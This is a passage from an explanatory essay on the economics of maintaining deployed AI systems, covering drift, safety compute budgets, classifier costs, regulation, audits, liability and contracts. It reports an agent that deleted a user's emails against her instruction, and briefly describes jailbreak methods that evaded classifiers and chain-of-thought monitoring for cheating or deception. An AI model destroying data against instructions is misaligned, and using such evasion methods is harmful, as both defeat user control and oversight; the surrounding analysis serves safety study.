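Drift and Project Ketchup, in which managers added to the algorithm's prices, could both have led Zillow to overpay. An algorithm that lags behind the market sets offers too low while price growth is speeding up and too high once it slows down. Someone with Zillow's records could separate the two causes by comparing each house's resale price with the algorithm's original price. If the original prices were about right, the managers' additions caused the loss.

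Zillow is a poor example of deferred maintenance because it updated its algorithm only months before the losses. The closest it came to dropping a check was in February 2021, when it began making initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert. But an expert's estimate would not have helped much if managers then added 8% to it.

### Why reports rarely describe neglect

None of these AI cases passes all three parts of the test. Berkeley and Knight Capital make it plausible that known but unfinished work can make an AI system fail too, but there are too few cases to estimate how often this happens. Published reports also probably undercount neglect.

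Bad releases are easier to notice and explain than drift. Complaints begin soon after the update, investigators can look for what changed, and the firm can often restore the old version, as OpenAI did. Drift in a risk score can't be traced to an update, and there is no better version to restore. We know about the drift in the Veterans' score only because researchers went back and checked.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The habit grew over several generations of models, without a sudden collapse in any test score, until it was hard to miss. A firm that compared each model only with the one before it could easily overlook such a habit. A slow fall in accuracy is harder to spot than mentions of goblins, and much more embarrassing to admit to.

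Firms decide what to put in their own reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly frank in theirs, and OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts. But a firm that postponed a safety check to save money has an obvious reason to leave that out, since anyone it harmed could quote the report in court. Outside investigations are more likely to reveal cost-cutting, as happened after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

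Published reports also come mostly from firms that look for faults. Suppose 1,000 firms audit their AI systems and have 100 serious faults between them, and another 1,000 don't audit and have 200. If the auditing firms find 80% of their faults, the others find 10%, and each firm publishes half of what it finds, there will be 40 reports from firms that audit and 10 from firms that don't. A reader who relied only on these reports could wrongly conclude that audits make faults more common.

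### Can incident databases count the causes?

Public databases collect far more incidents than any one firm reports, but maintenance failures are hard to count from them. A count requires knowing what maintenance a system was due for, when the firm last did it and why the firm put it off. Many entries come from news reports, which seldom include these details.

Accounts of the incident with Yue's inbox disagree even about how many emails the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an agent that tried to delete her emails, and explains in free text that it had lost her instruction during compaction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an intergovernmental database, describes a malfunction that deleted hundreds of emails. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox. Someone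 sorting incidents by cause could reasonably file this one under memory, disobedience or user error. Yue could explain what had happened because she works on AI, but most people would know only that their emails were gone.

The AI Incident Database added its entry almost four months after the event, so a count of recent incidents will be too low, whatever their cause.

Even careful people classifying incident reports would overcount a rare cause. Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents, 20 of them caused by postponed maintenance. If the classifiers recognise 16 of the 20 but wrongly attribute 5% of the other incidents to postponed maintenance, they will count 65 cases, 49 of them mistakes. To get a reliable figure, researchers would need the firms' own maintenance records, which are rarely public.

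### Judging a skipped check fairly

Once we know how an incident ended, any check that could have prevented it looks essential. Firms skip many checks with no ill effects, and nobody writes reports about those. It is fairer to judge a skipped check by comparing its cost with the risk the firm could have foreseen.

Not having a second technician check the servers looks like a poor decision even though Knight may not have imagined losing $460 million. It had lost nearly $7.5 million to a software mistake less than a year earlier. If the check would have cost $500, it was worth doing as long as it lowered the chance of another $7.5 million loss by more than about 1 in 15,000.

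OpenAI's decision is harder to judge. Its testers' doubts look important now, but the testers had only felt that the model was slightly off, and the trial with users had gone well. Ignoring the doubts would have been understandable if testers had said the same about most earlier updates and those updates had turned out fine. If they had rarely said it before, OpenAI should have waited.

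## How do firms budget for safety work?

A firm's budget could show that it is neglecting upkeep before anyone is harmed, but AI companies publish very little about what they spend on upkeep. Most of the figures they publish cover safety research, which looks for ways to make future models safe, or the computing needed to run safeguards, which check a system's inputs and answers while people use it. A firm could spend heavily on both and still never audit its deployed systems for drift.

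### Safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never came close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

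Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove the chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

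The promise was also vague enough to postpone. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years with the rest in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2%. That would break the promise if it meant 20% a year, but nobody could have called it broken in 2024 if most of the computing was due in the fourth year, and by then the team no longer existed. A firm that puts off recalibration because a new risk score is always ten months away can end up in much the same position.

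OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if it had kept the promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's total had since grown fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of it.

Anthropic has more recently published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is a share of research computing in one week, whereas OpenAI promised a share of all the computing it had secured at one date, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A single large experiment could also make one week unusual, and researchers may disagree about which projects count as safety work.

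The estimate is still more useful than a pledge because it describes what Anthropic did, and the company could repeat the estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate computing, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Oversight of agents is closer to maintenance than research spending is, but a firm can monitor what an agent does today without checking whether its behaviour has changed since last year.

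OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. It is easier to check that a firm has paid a grant than that it has kept an internal promise, but this grant doesn't pay for repairs to the systems OpenAI's customers use.

### Running safeguards

Firms have published much better figures for safeguards, partly because a check that runs on every request has an obvious cost. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are programs that look for attempts to extract dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and block the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the cost of the original version by counting the tokens that the classifiers would process in 1,000 real exchanges with Claude and pricing them at Anthropic's ordinary rates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts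 the extra computing at 23.7%. The classifiers made Claude refuse a further 0.38% of harmless requests and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then found attacks that the classifiers missed. Some split a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments of code and had the model put them back together. Others had the model answer in riddles or use innocent names for dangerous chemicals. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but about 50% more expensive, so the researchers looked for ways to make it cheaper.

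At first, a small, cheap classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A probe later replaced the small classifier. The probe is a simple formula that reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. The table shows the results. The middle two cost figures are approximate because they apply the paper's ratios to the original 23.7%.

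| Classifier system | Extra computing | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original, questions and answers checked separately | 23.7% | 19 |
| Questions and answers checked together | about 36% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | about 7% | 9 |
| Probe first, probe and larger classifier if needed | about 1% | 5 |

The final system's lower cost is much more certain than its better protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the original system's rate, they would have expected about four, but would have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. The share of harmless requests refused fell to 0.05%.

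The share Anthropic spent on this safeguard fell from 23.7% to 1%, but the tests suggest that protection improved, or at least got no worse. Spending is therefore a poor measure of safety even for safeguards, where the figures are best. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to improve the safeguard, since Cunningham and colleagues say the original system's computing requirements and refusals limited its practical use.

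OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. Anthropic instead reports the computing its safeguards add as a percentage of the computing used for everything else. Measured that way, OpenAI's 16% would be about 19%. Anthropic's original classifiers would also have taken about 19% of total computing, which is the measure OpenAI uses. OpenAI's 16% is the highest figure from a selection of launches, so it is weak evidence of the average.

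Choosing a model that is easier to monitor also adds cost. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that this catches much more misbehaviour than checking only the model's actions and answers. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model then needs more computing for each task, an extra cost that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The tax can instead be a loss of quality. If the firm spent the same extra computing on longer reasoning by the larger model, it would get slightly better answers that were harder to monitor.

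Suppose a provider could serve its customers for $1 million a month with the large model or $1.2 million with the small one, and customers would notice no difference in the answers. The tax would be $200,000 a month. A provider that competes on price has a reason not to pay it, just as it has a reason to skip upkeep that buyers cannot see. OpenAI trained each model in the experiment only once and tested the models on mathematics, science and programming, so the tax may differ in other work.

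Better hardware may make safeguards cheaper. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate that a new chip would let a small safety model return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a leading Nvidia chip. But nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and they both work for the start-up that designed it.

None of these figures includes the work of keeping the safeguards up to date. The original classifiers would have kept using 23.7% extra computing even if no one had looked for new attacks. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new defences, roughly a year's work for one person, which the 1% figure excludes. The hours figure is one of the few published for safety testing, but it covers the development of a new safeguard rather than routine checks on an old one.

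### Protecting time for repairs

Google has rules for its ordinary online services that are meant to stop urgent work and new features from crowding out repairs. Its site-reliability engineers, who keep services like search running, are supposed to spend no more than half their time on routine operations, such as answering alerts and handling requests by hand. The rest is for engineering that reduces future work, such as automating a task or removing the cause of repeated failures. If routine work takes more than half their time, managers can send some of it back to the developers who built the service, which gives those developers a reason to build services that need less attention.

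A cap could break the capability trap, in which each breakdown takes time away from preventing the next one. A service that fails too often would create work for its own developers, which should slow their work on new features.

The other rule is the error budget, which is how much a service may fail in a given period. If a service aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a month with a million requests. While budget remains, developers can keep releasing changes. Once it runs out, they are supposed to stop most releases and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. A team that wants to launch a feature therefore has its own reason to prevent failures, even if nobody rewards it for maintenance.

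Both rules would need some changes to protect the upkeep of an AI system. A hospital's risk model that has drifted still returns a score for every patient, so an error budget that counts failed requests would miss even bad errors in the scores. The cap on routine operations could even discourage upkeep, because drift audits that staff run by hand may count toward it. Automating the audits would solve this, but people would still have to judge whether a changed answer is better or worse.

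A shop could instead set a budget for wrong answers. Suppose it allows 1% of its agent's answers to be wrong and stops releasing changes when a monthly check finds more. If the true rate rose to 2% and staff checked 200 conversations a month, then about one month in four they would find no more than two errors and let releases continue. With 1,000 conversations, they would miss the problem only about one month in a hundred, but at three minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours a month. The shop would therefore have to budget staff time to measure accuracy, whereas software can count failed requests with almost no staff time.

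Firms may also have a rule that their teams don't follow. Managers under pressure can lower the reliability target, allow exceptions for important launches, or record routine work as engineering. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need staff time records and a list of the launches that firms stopped after a service had used up its error budget. OpenAI's superalignment team had a protected share of computing that managers could override. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's computing. A rule protects maintenance better if it takes effect automatically than if someone has to argue for it successfully every quarter.

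Hospitals have a similar problem, since radiologists who monitor AI want their job plans to include time for it. Surveys by consultancies and software vendors can't supply the missing evidence. Firms that sell monitoring tools benefit when monitoring looks important and neglected. A survey that asks about spending on "AI governance" may also count lawyers, filters and training courses together, so the total could rise without any increase in spending on upkeep.

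### A delay and a resignation

Because so little is published about upkeep, people may judge companies by their public behavior instead. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules to slow the development of the most capable AI and described steps that Anthropic had already taken (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, though no safety incident had prompted the delay. Amodei explains that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

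Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a firm with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by giving up six weeks. A company that always put speed ahead of safety would not have volunteered for that. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned how much Anthropic gave up, asking whether it had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on the later stages of training anyway. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

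The delay was also surprising given an earlier reading of the document that Anthropic filed to prepare for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded in October that the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and would not slow down unless its rivals did too. A month later, Anthropic had announced a delay of its own, so what a company tells investors may be a poor guide to what it will do.

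David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned from the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his essay of 3 October, which argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

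OpenAI has also slowed down at times. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company had paused training for two weeks after the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) says OpenAI delayed a model's release over safety concerns. These decisions suggest that OpenAI sometimes gives up time for safety, but a pause after an incident is weaker evidence of care than one before anything has gone wrong.

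Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and saw 12 launches up close, so his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's. But his job was to report on safety at launch, and he doesn't say in his essay how many checks OpenAI did or skipped afterwards. If he is right that OpenAI relies on trial and error, maintenance matters even more there than at a firm that tests longer before release, because OpenAI has to keep looking for the problems it expects to find after launch.

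Anthropic delayed a model that nobody was using yet. The delay might indirectly encourage maintenance, because the current system stays in use longer when its replacement comes later. For example, if the hospital company's new risk score was due in 11 months and slipped by six weeks, the current score would stay in use past the 12-month break-even point, and recalibrating it would become worthwhile. But the delay could also draw staff away from current models to work on security and alignment for the next one.

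Public gestures also bring a firm different rewards than upkeep does. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had already called for slower AI development in September, and a delay makes that call more credible. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Rivals then become more interested in adopting the practice. This may work well for a training delay, which is public, but it can't do much for drift audits unless recruits, customers and rivals can find out which companies run them. Stein's model also predicts that managers will protect spending that investors can see and cut spending that investors can't, so a company could delay a model and neglect upkeep for the same reason.

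### What a firm would have to publish

A useful report on upkeep would give the staff hours and computing it used, the number of overdue tasks, and the time taken to repair faults. For the totals to be meaningful, firms would have to count upkeep separately from new features, live filters and emergency repairs.

Staff hours would probably be a better measure of safety work than computing use. Suppose a shop's agent handles a million customer requests a month. If the shop updates the agent four times that month and reruns 1,000 old requests five times after each update, the audits add 20,000 runs, or about 2% of the customer total. Skipping them would save so little that the change could be lost in the bill's normal monthly variation. Staff who read the changed answers cost much more, and a manager in a hurry would cut their hours.

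Any of these figures could mislead on its own. The table compares two imaginary providers with similar numbers of customers.

| In the last quarter | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of upkeep | 600 | 90 |
| Share of computing used for upkeep | 2% | 0.3% |
| Drift audits overdue | 3 of 40 | 0 of 4 |
| Median time to repair a known fault | 18 days | 5 days |

Provider B has no overdue audits and repairs faults faster, but it scheduled only four audits and probably found only the most obvious faults. A firm can always clear its list of overdue work by planning less, so it would also have to publish its schedule and say when it cancelled an audit or made audits less frequent.

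Average repair times can also mislead if they leave out faults that are still open. If a firm finds ten faults, fixes eight within ten days and leaves two unfixed for a year, the average for completed repairs will be at most ten days. The report should include open faults and how long they have been open. Where possible, it should also measure repair time from the day a fault began, since a firm that rarely looks for faults will know of few and may repair those quickly. Anthropic did this in its account of Claude Code's problems in 2026.

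Such a report would show deferral directly. To tell whether the deferral amounted to under-maintenance, readers would need an estimate of how much each overdue task harmed everyone affected. A hospital can't estimate that harm without collecting the outcome data that a drift audit would have provided.

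## What makes firms do the work?

A regulator could require the hospital to collect that outcome data. Auditors, courts, insurers and customers can also give a firm reasons to do upkeep it would otherwise put off, and better tools can make the upkeep cheaper. But a firm can respond to any outside demand by producing records that satisfy whoever asked for them while the system keeps drifting. One way to tell whether a demand will lead to upkeep or only to paperwork is to ask whether a firm could meet it in full with a badly drifted system.

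### A legal duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform "throughout their lifetime". The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and the data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy.

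Such a duty takes away the firm's choice about whether to look for drift. As the hospital company's figures showed, it takes much less outside pressure to get a firm to repair known drift than to pay for an audit. So once the law requires the audit, a modest risk of lawsuits or lost contracts may be enough to get the drift repaired.

The EU has postponed most of these rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for products. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But the postponed chapter contains both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements its provider has to check, so the duty in Article 72 probably has little force until those dates.

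Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union's amending law extends the exemption to new copies of an old system. A provider could therefore launch a risk score in early 2028 and still be selling it in 2033 without any monitoring duty under the AI Act, though medical-device law may impose one. Adjusting the score's intercept probably wouldn't end the exemption, but rebuilding it with new inputs might, and a thorough redesign would. The provider therefore has a reason to avoid larger repairs.

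A provider that isn't exempt could still comply mostly through paperwork. The EU had planned a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but the Commission will now publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The EU says this lets providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. It may also let them choose measures they are sure to do well on. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, notes that the law requires monitoring although, according to NIST, there are no validated methods or agreed measures for it. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It would rather see a named reviewer, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

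The expected penalty also has to exceed what a firm saves by skipping maintenance. Suppose maintenance costs a provider $60,000 a year and inspectors examine one provider in 50 each year. The fine would have to exceed $3 million for the threat of inspection alone to make maintenance worthwhile. The amended law extends the lower maximum fines for small firms to mid-sized firms with fewer than 750 staff. This avoids ruining them over a single breach, but thinly funded firms also have the least reason to guard against rare disasters.

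### Permission to repair

Regulation can discourage upkeep if a firm needs new approval each time it changes an approved product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers avoid this with a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the performance the device must maintain. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

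Suppose a recalibration costs $60,000 and a new application would add $40,000. If drift costs the firm $5,000 a month, recalibration is worthwhile only if the system has more than 20 months left before replacement, compared with 12 months if no application is needed. A plan that removes the need for new applications and costs $50,000 to prepare would pay for itself at the second recalibration. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expects such plans to bring improvements to market much sooner, provided that companies make the changes exactly as planned.

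Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity". Manufacturers who don't expect to update their devices have little use for a plan, so the finding fits the prediction that firms neglect upkeep. But the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so many of these manufacturers had little time to use it. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

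A plan allows upkeep but doesn't require it, so a manufacturer can get one approved and never update its device. The FDA's more general guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives is still on its list to finalise.

### Advice to banks

US bank regulators give detailed advice on model upkeep but have made it explicitly optional. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, setting limits for acceptable performance, and considering recalibration when results stay outside those limits. It says that the people who challenge a model should have enough independence and influence to get it changed, and that banks should also monitor models they buy, even if the seller won't share the code or data.

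A bank faces no penalty for ignoring this guidance, because it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes, but the damage may already have happened by then.

The guidance defines model risk by its "adverse financial consequences", so it is better suited to a fraud detector that loses the bank money than to a credit model that wrongly turns borrowers away. It also leaves out generative AI and agents, although KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about both.

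The change may show why banks monitor their models. If they did it mainly to satisfy regulators, monitoring should decline after April 2026, especially for models whose mistakes harm borrowers more than the bank. If they did it because it saves money, monitoring should stay about the same.

### Outside auditors

In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders check their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection for the most capable models. The companies will use controls to monitor models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the controls work and that the problems they find get fixed. An external auditor will also assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members will receive all the reports.

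The accord goes further than a duty to monitor because it includes repairs. It creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The original accord had no deadlines. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before settling what the auditors will check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no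 deadline for finishing their work.

The dates make the promise easier to check than OpenAI's earlier pledge of computing power for safety research. In January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But customers may not learn what the auditor finds, because the reports go to the company's board.

Published audits could solve the problem that buyers can't see upkeep. In the earlier example of ten identical-looking providers, one spent $60,000 on upkeep that was worth $200,000 to its customers but couldn't charge them more for it. If an auditor could prove to hospitals that this provider did the work, the provider could raise its prices by up to $200,000 in total. After the $60,000 for upkeep, any audit fee below $140,000 would be worth paying.

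This depends on what the auditor checks. Confirming that a firm has a monitoring policy might take a day, whereas drawing a fresh sample of patients and comparing their predicted risks with what happened to them could take weeks. If both earn the same certificate, the firm will choose the quicker audit. Gauci notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires firms to have documented monitoring processes. A firm could document its process fully and still miss drift if the process measures the wrong things.

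A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid strict ones. A regulator or a group of customers could prevent this by assigning the auditor, paying from a common fund, and having a second auditor repeat some of the checks.

### Liability

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others. If the hospital company had to compensate patients and others for all the harm that drift causes them, it would recalibrate whenever the total benefit to the company and to them exceeded the cost. Canada's record on pipeline accidents suggests that liability can work.

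Liability works badly when nobody can trace the harm. Courts commonly require people who sue to show that a fault more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose a drifted score ranks 100 patients too low for a nurse to phone them, and all 100 end up in hospital, 20 of them only because nobody phoned. If nobody can tell which 20, each patient has a 20% chance of being one of them, so all 100 would lose in court and the company would pay nothing. If the score had caused 60 of the admissions, all 100 patients could win, and the company would pay for 40 admissions it didn't cause.

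A court could instead award each patient 20% of their losses. Someone would then have to estimate that percentage, using much the same data as a drift audit.

Audits can also create evidence against the firm that pays for them. Suppose the hospital company will replace its score in 24 months, and there is a 20% chance that the score has drifted. Repairing the drift would gain the company $60,000, so an audit is worth $12,000 on average and costs $6,000. But suppose any drift has already cost patients $180,000 over the past year. Patients could prove nothing without the audit's results, but with them would recover 30% of their losses. The audit now brings a 20% chance of paying $54,000 in damages, which adds $10,800 to its expected cost. The total, $16,800, is more than the audit is worth, so the company is better off not auditing. Higher damages would strengthen the incentive to avoid audits.

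EU law may have a similar effect. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system poses a serious enough risk must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Deployers must also monitor these systems, but a hospital that monitors superficially will rarely find reason to think that one poses such a risk.

Courts could correct this by treating a failure to look for problems as careless in itself. Legislators could also limit the damages a firm owes for past harm if it audits on schedule and promptly repairs what it finds. The limit should depend on the repair, because a firm protected just for auditing could ignore the results.

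### Insurance

Compulsory insurance can give firms a reason to do maintenance even when they are too poor to fear a lawsuit. In the earlier example, upkeep costing a small provider $60,000 a year would halve a 1% annual chance of causing $50 million of harm. An insurer covering all of that harm would expect to pay out $500,000 a year without the upkeep and $250,000 with it. It could therefore offer a provider that did the work an annual discount of up to $250,000, far more than the work costs.

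Insurance encourages upkeep only if the insurer can tell whether the provider does it. Otherwise the premium will be the same either way, and the provider will have even less reason to do the work than it had without insurance. Even a discounted premium of $250,000 could drive a small firm out of the market, as compulsory insurance did to some oil and gas drillers in Texas.

Insurers also have no reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim. They may insist on protection against leaks of customer data, which are often discovered, while ignoring drift in a risk score. If legislators want insurers to enforce maintenance, they first need to make the harm traceable.

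### Contracts between provider and deployer

When a hospital buys a risk score, it needs the provider to correct the score, and the provider needs the hospital's data on patient outcomes. Each can neglect its own part and blame the other. EU law doesn't fully settle who does what. A deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions for use, so the hospital has little to do if those instructions require little monitoring. The European Commission says the provider's own monitoring draws on data that "may be provided by deployers", so the hospital might provide none.

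A contract can be more precise. The table gives examples of terms that would assign each job to somebody.

| Term | Upkeep it assigns |
|---|---|
| The hospital sends outcomes to the provider every quarter | Collecting data |
| An outside analyst compares predicted and actual admissions | Drift audit |
| The provider corrects the score within 30 days if the two differ by more than 20% | Recalibration |
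| The agent's provider gives two weeks' notice of updates and keeps the old version available | Testing before a change |
| The agent's provider deletes customer notes after a year unless the shop renews them | Memory pruning |

How the provider is paid matters as much as these duties. A provider on a fixed annual fee makes more money if nobody finds drift, while one that charges for each repair makes more money the more drift it finds. It is therefore better for someone other than the provider to measure drift, whichever way the hospital pays.

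Chance can trigger a 20% limit even if the score hasn't drifted. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 10% risk of admission, the number admitted will be more than 20% away from the expected 100 about 3% of the time. With 200 patients and 20 expected admissions, this will happen about 29% of the time. A small hospital that relied on such a clause would often demand unnecessary repairs, so it should combine its results with those of similar hospitals or collect data for longer.

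A clause like this is harder to satisfy with paperwork than most regulations are, because a provider whose score has drifted badly is in breach even if its records are good. But contracts protect only the people who negotiate them. A hospital that isn't losing money from drift may prefer a cheaper score to a strict calibration clause, even if its patients would choose the clause.

### Cheaper upkeep

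If AI agents can do more of the checking and repair, firms may do more upkeep without outside pressure. Suppose agents cut the cost of the hospital company's recalibration from $60,000 to $20,000 and the cost of an audit from $6,000 to $1,000. With 10 months left, the company would have skipped both at the old costs. At the new costs, repairing known drift would gain it $30,000, and an audit would pay for itself if the chance of drift was above about 3%.

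The company would still do too little maintenance. At the new price, it recalibrates if replacement is more than four months away, but recalibrating would be worthwhile for everyone together if replacement were more than one month away. That gap has shrunk from nine months to three. The savings may be smaller in practice, because an agent can't make patients' outcomes arrive sooner.

The evidence on automated repair is mixed. Automatic updates worked well for the COVID-19 survival models, but Chauhan and colleagues' clean-ups badly damaged one agent's memory. Automation can repeat a bad repair many times before anyone notices.

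Someone also has to check the checking agent. A shop could slip 20 known mistakes into the answers that its checking agent reviews each month. If the agent catches 18, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the shop would need several months of results to know how far to trust it. A checking agent built on the same language model as the customer-service agent may also make the same mistakes, and one update to that model could make both agents worse.

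AI tools also help firms release changes faster, and each change may need its own audit. If a firm makes four updates a month and spends $500 testing each one, testing costs $2,000 a month. If AI cuts the cost per update to $150 but the firm makes 20 updates, the monthly total rises to $3,000. A manager may see only that total testing costs have risen and start skipping some tests.

The equation for agentic debt from Hydari and colleagues similarly implies that cheaper upkeep keeps a system in better condition only if repair speeds up along with changes to the system. In the earlier example, a moderate repair effort almost held the shop's memory debt score at 0.30. If the shop makes three times as many changes with no more care and the same repair effort, its score rises to 0.37 after a month. To keep the score from rising, the shop would have to remove about 43% of its debt every month.

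Automated monitoring can also become paperwork, like the error emails that Knight Capital's staff seldom read. An agent could write a drift report every night at almost no cost, and a hospital could store hundreds of them without correcting its score.

### The hospital and the shop

These remedies affect the hospital's risk score and the shop's customer-service agent very differently.

| Remedy | Risk score | Customer-service agent |
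|---|---|---|
| EU duty to monitor | Applies from August 2028 if the score counts as a high-risk medical device and isn't exempt | Probably doesn't apply |
| White House accord | Doesn't apply unless one of the six companies made the underlying model | Same, and never covers the shop's notes |
| Liability | Weak, because patients can't trace the harm | Stronger if a customer can trace a leaked address to the shop |
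| Contract terms | Can require accurate predictions | Can require notice of updates |
| Cheaper upkeep | Helps, but outcomes still take 90 days | Helps more, because staff can test a clean-up the same day |

A calibration standard is the most promising remedy for the hospital's score, because a provider can't meet it with a badly drifted score. A hospital that built its own score has no provider to hold to a contract, but the insurers that pay for its patients' care could make the same standard a condition of payment. They have a reason to, because they bear part of the cost when a nurse fails to phone the right patient.

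The shop already has good reason to remove notes that cause its own mistakes. Old notes about other people are a harder problem, and changing the default settings might help more than an audit. If memory services deleted personal notes after a year unless the shop chose to keep them, the shop would protect its former customers even if it did nothing.
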